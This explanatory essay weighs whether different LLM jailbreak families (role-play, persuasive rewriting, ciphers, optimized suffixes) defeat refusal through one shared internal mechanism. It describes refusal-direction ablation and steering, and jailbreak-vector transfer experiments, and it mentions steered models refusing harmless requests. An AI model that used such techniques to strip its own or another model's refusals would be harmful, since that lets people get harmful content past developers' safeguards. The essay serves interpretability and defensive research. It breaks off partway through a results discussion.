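# Shared cause or final common pathway: how to judge claims that jailbreaks work by one mechanism

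## How refusal works in a language model, and what "the same mechanism" can mean

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to answer a request its developers trained it to refuse. Some jailbreaks tell the model a story, some argue with it, some put the request into a cipher, and some attach a string of apparent gibberish found by a computer search. Several research groups have looked inside models as they process these prompts and report that the different kinds have similar effects there. They infer from this, with varying confidence, that jailbreaks share a mechanism.

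If many jailbreaks succeed by breaking the same mechanism, a developer can repair it and hope for protection even against techniques nobody has invented yet. But every successful jailbreak ends with a model that did not refuse, so they would all have something in common whatever their causes. To judge whether a similarity between jailbreaks points to a shared cause, one needs a rough picture of how a model comes to refuse.

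### From prompt to refusal

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token of the prompt into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Gemma 7B, a fairly small open model from Google, has 28 layers. In each layer, attention heads carry information from earlier token positions to later ones, and small neural networks called MLPs transform the information at a single position. Each of these components reads the current vector, computes something, and adds the result to that vector. The running total at each position is called the residual stream, and its values at a given moment are the model's activations. After the last layer, the model converts the total at the final position into probabilities for the next token, picks one, appends it to the text, and starts again.

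So the computation has an order, and each step is upstream of the steps after it and downstream of the steps before it. This is also why researchers often take their readings at the last token of the prompt. Anything that influences the first word of the answer has to reach that position by the final layer.

A model gets its fluency and most of its knowledge from being trained to predict large amounts of text. It learns to refuse later, in fine-tuning, when developers train it on examples of following ordinary instructions and declining harmful ones. Fine-tuning seems to adjust mechanisms the model already has, shifting its activations toward regions that produce the wanted behavior, and probably adds few new ones.

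A jailbreak family is a group of jailbreaks that share a technique. Four are common in the research:

- Role-play: the prompt asks the model to answer as a fictional character who has no rules.
- Persuasive rewriting: the prompt supplies a respectable reason for the request, such as a safety course that needs the material.
- Encoding: the prompt puts the request into a cipher or some other unusual notation.
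- Optimized suffix: a program tries out many strings of characters and keeps one that makes refusal less likely when it stands at the end of the request.

These prompts seem to have little in common. A cipher might prevent harm recognition, the model's internal representation that a request is harmful, which is distinct from its decision to refuse. A role-play prompt can leave the harmful content in plain view, so if it works, it presumably affects something else, perhaps whether harm recognition leads to refusal. These are guesses based on how the prompts look, which is poor evidence about what happens in the model's layers.

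### A direction for refusal

Most research on this question starts from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024). The researchers first looked for a "refusal circuit", a set of individual attention heads and neurons that together produce refusals. As they recount in an April 2024 preview post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, they found the rough outlines of one but could not learn much from it, and then tried a simpler approach.

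They ran a model on a set of harmful instructions and on an equally large set of harmless ones, and recorded the residual stream at the last token of each prompt. For each layer they took the average over the harmful prompts and subtracted the average over the harmless ones:

r = (1/n) Σ x(harmful prompt i) − (1/n) Σ x(harmless prompt j)

Here x is the residual stream vector at that layer and n is the number of prompts in each set. The result, r, is a difference-of-means vector. Dividing r by its length gives r̂, a vector of length one that points in the same direction. Every layer yields a candidate, and for the refusal direction the team chose the one that best suppressed refusal on a separate set of harmful instructions.

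With a direction in hand, one can intervene. Ablation removes it. Each time a component is about to add its output c to the residual stream, the experimenter subtracts the part of c that lies along r̂:

c′ = c − (c · r̂) r̂

The dot product c · r̂ measures how far c points along the direction. Arditi and colleagues removed the component along this direction at every layer and token position, so that the model could never represent the direction.

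Steering adds a vector to the residual stream, or subtracts one, while the model runs. In the preview post the team steered at only one layer, the layer from which the direction came. They set the signal along r̂ on harmless prompts to the average value a that it takes on harmful prompts:

x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂ + a r̂

For example, suppose the residual stream held just two numbers, averaging (5, 1) for harmful prompts and (2, 1) for harmless ones. The difference is (3, 0), so r̂ is (1, 0). Ablation sets the first number to zero, turning (5, 1) into (0, 1). Steering turns the harmless average, (2, 1), into the harmful one, (5, 1). Real directions involve thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same.

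In 13 open chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters, removing one direction stopped the model from refusing harmful instructions, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. The removal test in the post used 100 harmful instructions in ten categories, from disinformation to malware. The team searched the answers for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry". Because an answer without such a phrase isn't necessarily harmful, they also had a separate classifier model judge whether the text was safe. The addition test used 128 harmless instructions. With the direction added, Gemma 7B refused to list five books about machine learning on the ground that doing so would be unethical.

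The paper also reports that adding an optimized suffix, a type of jailbreak, to harmful requests weakened the signal along the refusal direction. This result is much narrower than the rest of the work because it covers only one suffix on one model. Still, it raised the possibility that jailbreaks work by weakening this signal, an idea that later studies took up for other families.

The "refusal direction" explains less than its name suggests. *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* uses the name for convenience and makes no claim about what the direction represents. It might represent "harm", "danger", or something no person could put into words. A difference of means picks up whatever differs on average between two sets of prompts, and the harmful prompts are mostly the ones the model refuses, so the method can't easily separate harm from refusal. The paper also selects the direction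 for its ability to turn refusal off. Success on fresh prompts therefore confirms that intervening on the direction can turn refusal off, but it is little evidence about what normally activates the direction.

A single direction may not fully explain refusal. The team acknowledged that a better method might find a cleaner direction, and that models with different training might not show the pattern. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) has since reported four directions that produce different styles of refusal.

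### The bottleneck hypothesis

The team based these experiments on a hypothesis about how the model computes a refusal. Requests for malware, a fraud scheme and a harassing message have little in common as text, but the team proposed that many such requests lead to one intermediate feature. A feature is a property that the model represents internally, often as a direction. They called this one the "should refuse" feature and drew it as a bottleneck, a single node between many kinds of harmful request and the words of the refusal. Once the feature is present, the model stays in a refusing mode over many tokens.

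The hypothesis predicts that erasing the feature should block refusal and that injecting it should cause refusal. The interventions produced both results, which is decent evidence that something like a bottleneck exists in these models. The results don't establish the details of the drawing, which the post describes as stylized for teaching purposes. The post adds that the team did not fully understand how the direction is computed from harmful text or how it leads to the words of a refusal.

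Under the bottleneck hypothesis, many harmful requests converge on one refusal feature, but jailbreaks need not all defeat that feature in the same way. A jailbreak could act on the feature itself, on any of the upstream steps that normally produce it, or downstream, by getting the model to comply even though the feature is present. The team said it could not yet explain the upstream steps, and a common cause of different jailbreaks, if there is one, could well lie there.

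### Two claims under one name

A lamp can go dark because its cord is broken, a fuse has blown, or the whole street has lost power. In all three cases, someone measuring the current at the bulb would correctly find none. The faults have that in common, but mending the cord won't fix a power cut.

Now suppose the lamp goes out whenever somebody plugs in a kettle, a heater or an iron, because each one blows the same fuse. The appliances differ as much as the three faults did, and the reading at the bulb is again zero, but this time all three put out the light through one earlier event, the blown fuse. Moving the lamp to another circuit protects it from all three, and very likely from a toaster that nobody has plugged in yet.

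The claim that jailbreaks share a mechanism can mean two things. It can mean that different families of jailbreaks end at the same late stage: whatever the prompt did earlier, the refusal signal is weak or absent by the end of the computation, and the model begins to comply. That stage is a final common pathway, the last stage that every route to an outcome must pass through. The claim can also mean that the families have a shared cause, so that several of them succeed by disturbing the same earlier step in the model's processing.

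Under the last clause of that definition, a disturbance common to two attacks is a shared cause only if it explains why both succeed. A role-play prompt and a cipher might both disturb some early step, but if the cipher succeeds for a different reason, that disturbance is not a shared cause. "Earlier" means upstream of the stage at which refusal disappears, not necessarily in the first few layers. A shared cause also need not cover every family of jailbreaks. Two families may have an early step in common, while a third shares only the final stage with them.

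"Final common pathway" comes from physiology and is not an established term in jailbreak research. Charles Sherrington set out the principle in a 1904 address, which the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science lists as *The Correlation of Reflexes and the Principle of the Common Path*. A motor neuron receives excitatory and inhibitory signals from many other nerve cells, and their sum determines what it passes on to the muscle. Lancaster University's *Final common pathway* gives this as the standard example and notes that developmental psychologists have borrowed the phrase as a metaphor. The muscle's contraction does not reveal which of the many inputs set it off, and this feature carries over to jailbreaks.

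Published findings do not always fit neatly under one of the two claims. *JailbreakScope* (2026), a study of seven jailbreak strategies on five models, reports that jailbreaks generally strengthen the components that favor an affirmative answer and suppress those that produce refusal. Taken alone, that finding describes the late stage. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) go further. They extract a jailbreak vector, the average change in the residual stream when a given jailbreak is added to harmful requests, and find that a vector from one class of jailbreaks can be used to weaken jailbreaks of quite different classes. They take this to suggest that diverse jailbreaks "may exploit a common internal mechanism", which reads most naturally as a claim about a shared cause.

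Some families of jailbreak may share a mechanism while others do not. *NeuroBreak* (2025), which examines jailbreaks at the level of individual neurons, includes a case study in which an expert compared several kinds of attack. The expert concluded that some families exploit a shared failure pathway, while rewritten instructions take a separate and stealthier route. This is weak evidence, because it is one expert's reading of one set of comparisons. It does suggest asking which families share a mechanism, at which step, and whether the attacks actually succeed through that step.

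## What the success of a jailbreak already implies about refusal

Suppose a research group tests a role-play prompt and an optimized suffix on the same model. Whenever either one works, the refusal signal is weak by the time the model begins to answer. This looks like evidence that the two work in the same way. But how likely would the finding be if they had nothing in common upstream? At the output itself it would be certain:

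1. A jailbreak succeeds only if the model gives an answer in place of a refusal.
2. So in every successful case, whatever the technique, refusal is absent from the output.
3. That absence is equally likely (in fact, certain) whether the jailbreaks have a shared cause or separate ones.
4. An observation that is equally likely under two hypotheses favors neither of them.

The first step is close to a definition, because researchers write it into the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that a jailbreak gets the model to answer. The simplest way to compute an ASR is keyword matching, which counts every reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. A stricter way is StrongREJECT, a scoring scheme from Souly and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. A language model acts as judge and rates how specific (s) and how convincing (c) the reply is, each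 from 1 to 5. It also sets r to 1 if the reply is a refusal and to 0 if it isn't. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write the score as

z = (1 − r)(s + c − 2) / 8

A reply with s = 4 and c = 3 scores 0.625, which counts as a success because it is above 0.5. If the judge sees a refusal, the score is zero whatever the other ratings are, so the score "can only be positive if the model fails to refuse" (*Jailbreak-Tuning*, 2025).

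### Weighing similarity at different depths

Biologists met this problem long before anyone built a language model. Whales and fish both have a streamlined body and fin-like limbs. Darwin thought this almost worthless as evidence that they descend from a common ancestor, because both groups had adapted to swimming. Sober and Steel (2015), in *Similarities as Evidence for Common Ancestry*, make the idea precise with the law of likelihood. An observation O favors hypothesis H1 over hypothesis H2 if O is more probable under H1, and the strength of the evidence is the likelihood ratio:

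Pr(O | H1) / Pr(O | H2)

In the simplest case they treat, where any common ancestor is very recent, the ratio for a shared trait is about 1/p, where p is the probability that a species has the trait. A trait with p = 0.01 gives a ratio of 100, and as p approaches 1 the evidence disappears. They also prove that, under fairly general assumptions, a similarity always favors common ancestry at least a little. One assumption is that no relevant probability is exactly 0 or 1. Among successful jailbreaks, the absence of refusal has a probability of exactly 1, so the proof doesn't cover it.

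The calculation also works for similarities inside the model. Let a be the probability of seeing the similarity if the jailbreaks have a shared cause, and b the probability of seeing it if their causes are separate. Starting from even odds, the probability of a shared cause after the observation is a / (a + b). The numbers below are invented:

| Where the jailbreaks look alike | a (shared cause) | b (separate causes) | Ratio | Probability of a shared cause |
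|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the output | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 | 50% |
| At a middle stage | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 60% |
| At an early stage | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | about 89% |

The evidence gets stronger further upstream because b falls so much, although a also falls in the table, since an early measurement might miss a real similarity. This pattern assumes that separate causes look different early on and converge as they near the output, which is plausible but could be wrong. Two jailbreaks that each add several hundred words to a request might look alike in the first layers merely because both prompts are long. Separate causes would then produce early similarity much more often than one time in ten, and the 89% would be far too high. Researchers have to check how quickly the routes converge in each model.

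The starting odds matter as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) gives the example of a theatre troupe whose two leading actors often eat together. The food is tainted on 10% of nights. Each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 if it is tainted and 0.1 if it isn't. Both actors falling ill is therefore 64 times as likely if the food is tainted (0.64 against 0.01). When both are ill, the probability that the food was tainted is still only about 88%, because tainted food is uncommon. Nobody knows how common shared causes are among jailbreaks, so the table assumes even odds for convenience.

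### Keeping only the successes

The principle in that entry's title comes from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. Hofer-Szabó's *The Reichenbachian Common Cause* quotes a passage in which Reichenbach imagines that both lamps in a room suddenly go out. We look for a burned-out fuse, because it would be an "improbable coincidence" for both bulbs to fail at once. We can extend the example to an electrician who visits only rooms in which both lamps are already out. Finding two dark lamps in every room is then no longer a coincidence that needs explaining.

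A researcher who analyzes only successful jailbreaks is in a similar position. If some internal quantity predicts whether the model will refuse, nearly every case kept will lie on the "answer" side of it, whatever each jailbreak did upstream. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026), a study of models that take images as well as text, computes its jailbreak directions from samples sorted by outcome. It keeps a sample only if a keyword list and two judge models agree on the label. This makes the labels cleaner, but it also means that outcome is what separates the groups. Ball and colleagues' work on jailbreak vectors also relies on successful cases.

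An example shows how much this can hide. Nguyen and colleagues tried eight attacks on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with 50 harmful requests. By the StrongREJECT criteria, a layered science-fiction story (DeepInception) succeeded on 25 requests and an optimized suffix (GCG) on 14. Those counts are real, and the rest of the example is invented. Say the model has an internal refusal score from 0 to 10, refuses whenever the score is 5 or more, and averages 8 on the plain requests:

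| | Average score in successes | Average score in failures | Average over all 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science-fiction story | 3 (25 requests) | 6 (25 requests) | 4.5 |
| Optimized suffix | 3 (14 requests) | 8 (36 requests) | 6.6 |

Both attacks lower the score from 8 to 3 when they succeed, but they differ when they fail. A failed story still lowers the score, though not enough, while a failed suffix seems to have no effect on it. This difference wouldn't prove that the attacks have separate causes, but researchers who studied only successes would miss it.

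A real study that kept the failures shows why they matter. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, took harmful requests that models refused and put each one inside a role-play prompt. They paired every request with a harmless one on the same topic, and measured the average difference between the two groups inside the model. They then compared this difference, r for the plain requests and δ for the role-play versions, with the score

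ρ = (δ · r) / (r · r)

A score near 1 means the contrast between harmful and harmless is as strong under role-play as without it, and a score near 0 means the contrast has nearly vanished along that direction. In the later layers of three models, at the tokens just before the answer begins, the score was 0.09 to 0.14 when role-play stopped the model from refusing and 0.26 to 0.30 when the model still refused.

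So the contrast had lost most of its strength even in the failures. Someone who saw only the successes would find a drop of about 90% and might credit all of it with causing the jailbreak, though a drop of about 70% was evidently compatible with refusing. (In two of the three models, the role-play prompts also lacked a standard system message that the plain prompts had, so role-play may not account for the whole drop.)

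Repeated attempts make the selection stronger. Researchers often count a request as a success if any one of K replies passes the judge. If each reply has an independent probability p of passing, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p = 0.01 and 90 attempts, the chance is about 60%. Nguyen and colleagues sent each of 50 requests to Llama 2-7B 100 times without any jailbreak. For half of the requests, at least one reply passed the StrongREJECT criteria. A collection of those passing replies would contain no refusals, and a jailbreak mechanism could not explain this because no jailbreak was used.

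Applying Reichenbach's principle also requires data on failed jailbreak attempts, because the principle is about correlation rather than similarity. For example, Latin words that begin with "du" tend to have Armenian counterparts that begin with "erk". The sounds are nothing alike, but the pattern is evidence that the languages have a common ancestor. Similarly, a cipher and a role-play prompt are correlated if they succeed on the same requests more often than chance would predict, which can't be computed from successes alone. Even a clear correlation might only mean that the model's refusal is weak for some requests and nearly any jailbreak overcomes it.

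### Replies that are neither answer nor refusal, or both

The first step of the argument treats answering and refusing as alternatives, but a model can say it refuses and then provide what was requested. Judges classify such replies differently. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) has a separate label for replies that give some harmful content with heavy caveats, and counts them as harmful. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) instructs its judge to treat partial compliance as compliance. The keyword judge in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) would count many of the same replies as refusals, because it labels a reply a refusal if any of 30 phrases appears anywhere in the text.

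For mixed replies, it's wrong to infer that refusal is absent from the output, but we can still infer that any refusal did not keep the harmful content out. This also follows from success alone, so it is equally likely under shared and separate causes, and the argument still holds. However, the internal refusal signal might be entirely normal in some of these cases.

The opposite mismatch, a reply that neither refuses nor answers, is surprisingly common. Nguyen and colleagues translated their requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, for which models have little training text. Across three models, this attack succeeded in 144 of 150 cases by keyword matching but in only 4 by the StrongREJECT criteria. When they read one set of 50 replies from the model Vicuna, 31 merely translated the request back into English, apparently because the model had taken translation to be the task.

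If a study of mechanisms labeled its successes by keyword, it would count such cases as successes along with persuasive prompts that had obtained real answers. Both would show a weak refusal signal. In the translations, the model may have misunderstood the request, which would be a failure of the attack as well as the model. *Jailbreak-Tuning* also found that attacks using ciphers and rare languages had lower StrongREJECT scores than their refusal rates would suggest, probably because the encoding makes the answers worse.

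An attacker can also divide a harmful request into questions that look harmless one at a time. The model answers each of them without any part of its refusal mechanism failing, because none is a question it was trained to refuse.

### Suppressed or never triggered

A low refusal reading just before the answer has at least two possible explanations: the signal arose and then disappeared, or it never arose. How to repair the model depends on which happened. If the signal never arises because the model doesn't recognize the harm, protecting the signal later in the computation won't help.

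Arditi and colleagues describe their optimized suffix as suppressing the refusal direction. A random suffix of the same length left the direction strong. They then looked at the eight attention heads that contribute most to it. These heads normally attend to the harmful instruction, but with the optimized suffix they attended mostly to the suffix, and their contribution fell sharply. This suggests that when the suffix was present, the heads never wrote much of the refusal signal in the first place, so "suppressed" may be misleading.

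Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, show more clearly how a signal can arise and then disappear. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) tracked a refusal score through these models' reasoning about harmful requests. In models with poor safety results, the score stayed high for most of the reasoning and then dropped over the last few tokens before the output. These models failed without a jailbreak, but they still show that a researcher who measured only the final token could not tell a signal that had dropped from one that had never existed.

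The model may also recognize that a request is harmful and still not refuse it. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, examined optimized suffixes, persuasion and prompt templates, and found that some jailbreaks lower the refusal signal without reversing the model's internal judgment that the request is harmful. The role-play study by Chowdhury and colleagues fits this pattern. Even when the jailbreak worked, the harmful-harmless contrast kept 75% to 80% of its normal strength at the tokens of the request itself, and it was weak only where the answer begins. Chowdhury and colleagues call this a positional pattern and not an identified mechanism, because the tokens at the two positions also have different context. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that role-play works by hiding the harm from the model.

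### Why one late stage would still be a discovery

A similarity that success guarantees is no evidence of a shared cause, but success guarantees only a similarity in output, not in any particular direction inside the model. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each of 50 requests 100 times. The activations at the end of a given prompt were the same every time, because chance enters only when the model picks its tokens. Yet for 25 of the requests, the model gave at least one answer that the judge counted as harmful, even though a single attempt at each had produced none. The true figure may be lower, because the judge makes mistakes and picking the best of 100 replies amplifies them. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) studied prompts for which different chains of thought led the same model to refuse on one run and comply on another. Success therefore doesn't require low activation along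 the refusal direction at the end of the prompt, and some attacks may succeed while that direction is still active.

If jailbreaks from several families all weaken the same internal direction, defenders of a common mechanism can fairly say that this doesn't follow from the jailbreaks' success alone. A jailbreak succeeds if the model doesn't refuse, whatever the reason. The model could have had one late stage for requests about violence and another for fraud, or one that responds to the request and another that responds to its own half-written answer. Different attacks could then have succeeded by weakening different directions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* reports four refusal directions, which shows that this is a real possibility.

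Sober and Steel point out that biologists regard the near-universality of the genetic code as strong evidence of common ancestry. They do so even though the code does the same job in every living thing and might seem to be just another useful trait, like the shape that whales and fish share. This is probably because organisms need some code but not this particular one, so the fact that they share it needs an explanation. Similarly, a successful jailbreak has to remove the refusal, but it doesn't have to do so through this one direction.

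But the fact to be explained is about the model. If the bottleneck hypothesis is true of that model, every attack on it has to get past the same late stage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probability of all the attacks lowering one direction is 0.9 if the model has a single late stage and 0.3 if it has several. Finding that they all lower it then raises the probability of a single late stage from 50% to 75%. This finding is much weaker evidence for a shared cause upstream, because in a model with a single late stage, attacks with separate causes would probably lower that direction too.

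Philosophers of mind call a related situation multiple realizability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* describes the thesis that one mental kind, such as pain, can occur in creatures whose physical states have nothing in common at the physical level. The same is true of ordinary functional kinds such as mousetraps, since two mousetraps may not have a single part in common. "Refusal has failed" may be a description of this sort. It can be true, and useful for reliably predicting what the model will do next, even if the failures share no single upstream event. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim responded to multiple realizability by looking for local explanations, one for each type of structure. For jailbreaks, that would mean explaining how one family works in one model before making claims about jailbreaks in general.

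Even one prompt may need more than one local explanation. Chowdhury and colleagues divided their role-play prompts into parts and looked for the components of Llama-3.1-8B through which each part acts. For the fictional scenario, three attention heads in layer 15 had the largest effect. Replacing their output with what it would have been without the scenario reduced harmful compliance by 56 percentage points. For the instructions about how to respond, the most influential component they tested was an MLP in layer 10, and the same kind of replacement reduced harmful compliance by 33 points. These results come from one model, and the researchers do not claim to have traced complete pathways, but two parts of a single jailbreak seem able to weaken refusal through different components.

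Whether that makes them two mechanisms depends partly on why one is drawing the distinction. *Multiple Realizability* (Polger, 2024) requires the underlying states to be "relevantly" different. For a developer, the relevant question is whether repairing one route would leave the other open.

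## Interpreting experiments in which one jailbreak's vector cancels another

When two jailbreaks might look alike only because both succeed, a researcher can intervene instead of comparing them. Suppose she measures how a role-play prompt changes a model's residual stream, then subtracts that change while the model processes a different jailbreak, such as an optimized suffix, and the model refuses. If the two jailbreaks worked in unrelated ways, it is hard to see why subtracting the effect of one would stop the other.

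Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, ran this experiment with many kinds of jailbreak. They conclude that "different jailbreak classes use a shared underlying mechanism", although in their abstract they write only that this "may" be so. The work first appeared in 2024, so the models are old and small by current standards, but the reasoning doesn't depend on their age.

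### The experiment and its results

The team collected 26 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful prompts, and tested seven open chat models. Four of these are easy to jailbreak (Vicuna 13B, Vicuna 7B, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B). The other three (Llama 2 13B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.2 3B) resist most of the 26 types.

The types vary a good deal. One asks the model to play an amoral chatbot invented by Machiavelli. "Refusal suppression" forbids words such as "cannot" and "unfortunately", "distractors" buries the request among harmless writing tasks, and GCG appends an optimized suffix. For each type, the procedure was:

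1. Write 282 harmful requests twice, once with the jailbreak and once without.
2. Record the residual stream at the last token of the instruction, in a middle layer (layer 20 in the largest models).
3. Subtract the plain version's activations from the jailbroken version's and average over the pairs. This gives the jailbreak vector.
4. Scale all the vectors to the same length.
5. Take 20 prompts on which some jailbreak type succeeded, subtract a vector at every token position while the model runs, and count how many prompts still succeed.

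The researchers built vectors only for jailbreak types that worked reasonably often on a given model, which left 12 to 14 types for each of the four susceptible models. They steered only on successful jailbreaks, so the attack success rate before steering is always 100%.

The jailbreak vectors point in similar directions. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions have a cosine close to 0. On the susceptible models, every pair of jailbreak vectors had a positive cosine, and the mean was between 0.49 and 0.66 depending on the model.

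Subtracting one jailbreak's vector also makes other types of jailbreak fail more often. On the same four models, it reduced the ASR from 100% to between 0 and about 14%, averaged over all the types each vector was tried on (including its own). Qwen refused nearly everything. The GCG vector, derived from strings of gibberish, reduced the ASR to zero on all three models for which the team built it. On the Llama models the ASR fell to between 0 and 18%, but this part of the study covers only two or three jailbreak types and 37 to 50 prompts per model.

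A random vector of the same length left the attack success rate (ASR) at 57% to 71% on the susceptible models. Part of the drop therefore comes from disturbing the model, so a fair test compares a jailbreak vector's ASR with these figures rather than with 100%. On Vicuna 13B, the random vector "stopped" every distractor prompt because the model printed only a line break.

In the reverse test, the researchers added jailbreak vectors to plain harmful requests. The susceptible models complied with 27% to 93% of them, compared with at most 19% for a random vector.

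The effect of subtracting a jailbreak vector depends on the layer. On Qwen, which has 40 layers, vectors extracted and subtracted at layer 4 left the ASR at 63% to 74%, only slightly below the 77% with a random vector. At layers 15 and 25, the ASR fell below 28% for every type. At layer 40 it was 25% to 43%, but many outputs had collapsed into one repeated token, so that drop is weak evidence that the vectors cancelled the jailbreaks.

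Steering also lowered the models' accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The drop was up to 2.8 percentage points for the Vicuna models and MPT, up to 5 points for the Llama models, and 16 points for Qwen, where the cancellation was most complete.

### What a shared refusal signal predicts by itself

Imagine that every family of jailbreak has its own upstream cause, and that the only effect they share is a weaker refusal signal. Write the jailbreak vector of family A as

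v_A = −0.7 r̂ + u_A

Here r̂ is the refusal direction, with length one, and u_A is everything else the jailbreak changes. Let u_A be perpendicular to r̂ and to the remainder of every other family, so that the families have nothing else in common. If each jailbreak vector has length one, the cosine of any two is their dot product:

v_A · v_B = (−0.7)(−0.7) + u_A · u_B = 0.49 + 0 = 0.49

This is already the lowest of the mean similarities that Ball and colleagues measured.

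Now suppose that a plain harmful request has a score of 1.0 along r̂ and that the model refuses whenever the score is 0.5 or more. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, uses a threshold model of this kind for refusal. The scores then work out as follows:

| Input | Refusal score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 1.0 | Refuses |
| The request with jailbreak A | 1.0 − 0.7 = 0.3 | Answers |
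| The request with jailbreak A, minus B's vector | 0.3 + 0.7 = 1.0 | Refuses |
| Plain harmful request, plus B's vector | 1.0 − 0.7 = 0.3 | Answers |
| Harmless request with a score of 0, minus B's vector | 0 + 0.7 = 0.7 | Refuses |

Jailbreak B's vector cancels jailbreak A completely, and adding that vector to a plain request works as a jailbreak. Both main results of the experiment appear even though the two jailbreak families share no upstream cause. Similarly, paracetamol lowers a fever from flu and a fever from an infected wound in the same way, but this doesn't show that flu and the wound have the same cause.

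It is also misleading to say that the subtraction "undoes" jailbreak A. It restores only the refusal score. The residual stream still contains u_A, which is A's other effects on the model, and now also contains −u_B, which comes from a jailbreak the user never tried.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that transfer has a probability of 0.95 if the jailbreaks have a shared cause and 0.9 if they share only a late refusal signal. Someone who was undecided, at 50%, should then raise their probability of a shared cause to about 51% after observing transfer.

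If the explanation in the last row of the table is right, steering would also make the model refuse harmless requests. MMLU is a poor test for this because it measures accuracy, which can fall without the model refusing anything. Ball and colleagues left further benchmarks to future work. They suggest using jailbreak vectors as a defense, but anyone who wants to do that would need to measure over-refusal first.

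### The Italian control and the shared baseline

Activations in language models tend to cluster in a narrow cone, so any two vectors could have a positive cosine similarity. The researchers therefore built two control vectors for comparison. One came from translating the harmful requests into Italian, which rarely works as a jailbreak (about 4% of requests succeeded on Vicuna 13B). The other was the difference between happy and sad statements. The jailbreak vectors were most similar to each other, less similar to the Italian vector, and least similar to the happiness vector, although the gaps were smaller on MPT.

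This result is good evidence that the cone doesn't explain everything. It doesn't distinguish a shared cause from a shared late signal, because both predict it. Under either account, a translation that leaves refusal intact wouldn't be expected to contain the −0.7 r̂ component.

The order of the three similarities also has a more mundane explanation. Every jailbreak vector subtracts the same thing, the average activation on plain harmful requests. Call this average m₀, and let m_A and m_B be the averages with jailbreaks A and B. Suppose that all three, measured from some common midpoint, have length one and are perpendicular to each other, so that the two jailbreaks are completely unrelated. Then

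(m_A − m₀) · (m_B − m₀) = m₀ · m₀ = 1

Each difference has length √2, so the cosine is 1/(√2 · √2) = 0.5. Two unrelated jailbreaks get a cosine of 0.5 just because the researcher compared both with the same plain prompts.

An Italian translation presumably stays closer to the plain request than a jailbreak does. If its average has a dot product of 0.8 with m₀ and is unrelated to m_A, the cosine between the Italian vector and v_A is only about 0.22. The happiness vector has a different baseline, so its expected cosine is 0. Ball and colleagues found the same order, which this calculation produces without assuming any jailbreak mechanism.

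The baseline matters for steering too. Subtracting v_B is the same as adding m₀ − m_B, so the experimenter is adding the average activation for plain harmful requests to the model's activations at every token. The models refuse most of these requests, so this addition probably has some tendency to restore refusal.

The team's collection contains a better control than Italian. Three of the 26 types closely copy effective jailbreaks but mostly fail. For example, the inverted form of refusal suppression has the same layout and about the same length as the original, but it invites the model to apologize and to use words such as "cannot" freely. On Vicuna 13B, it succeeds on 5% of requests, compared with 84% for the original. If the vector for this failed copy resembled the other jailbreak vectors as much as they resemble each other, much of the similarity would come from the format of the prompts.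 The main analysis leaves these three types out because they rarely work.

### Removing the harmfulness direction

The most informative control targets the proposed mechanism directly. Ball and colleagues suspected that jailbreaks work by weakening harm recognition. They computed a harmfulness vector h, the average difference between harmful questions and harmless ones that ChatGPT had written to resemble them. On most models h had a clearly negative cosine with the jailbreak vectors. They then removed it from each jailbreak vector:

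residual vector = v − ((v · h) / (h · h)) h

The researchers computed the harmfulness vector h at the last token of the instruction, using nearly the same method that Arditi and colleagues used for the refusal direction, and adding h made the models refuse harmless questions. The vector may therefore measure refusal at least as much as harm. The researchers were aware of this problem and cite Arditi and colleagues' finding that the tokens closing the instruction encode the decision to refuse. When they repeated the analysis with a vector averaged over all the instruction's tokens, the drop in harmfulness was smaller on every model except MPT.

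If h is close to r̂, the toy model makes two predictions. A residual vector contains only u_B, so subtracting it should leave jailbreak A at a score of 0.3 and bring the ASR back up to about where it is with a random vector. The cosine between residual vectors should also fall to 0.

The first prediction does moderately well. These are the average ASRs after steering:

| Model | Jailbreak vector | Residual vector | Random vector |
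|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2.3% | 48.0% | 66.2% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.4% | 39.7% | 56.5% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1% | 29.6% | 61.3% |
| MPT 7B | 4.5% | 6.6% | 71.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 58.3% | 80.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.5% | 18.8% | 85.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.1% | 35.4% | 57.2% |

(For Llama 3 8B, the paper's summary repeats the residual figure for Llama 3.2 3B, apparently by mistake. The 18.8% is the average of its detailed results.)

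Removing one direction from the jailbreak vectors left them with a little over a quarter of their original effect on Vicuna 13B and Llama 2 13B, about half on Qwen, and nearly all of it on MPT, compared with a random vector.

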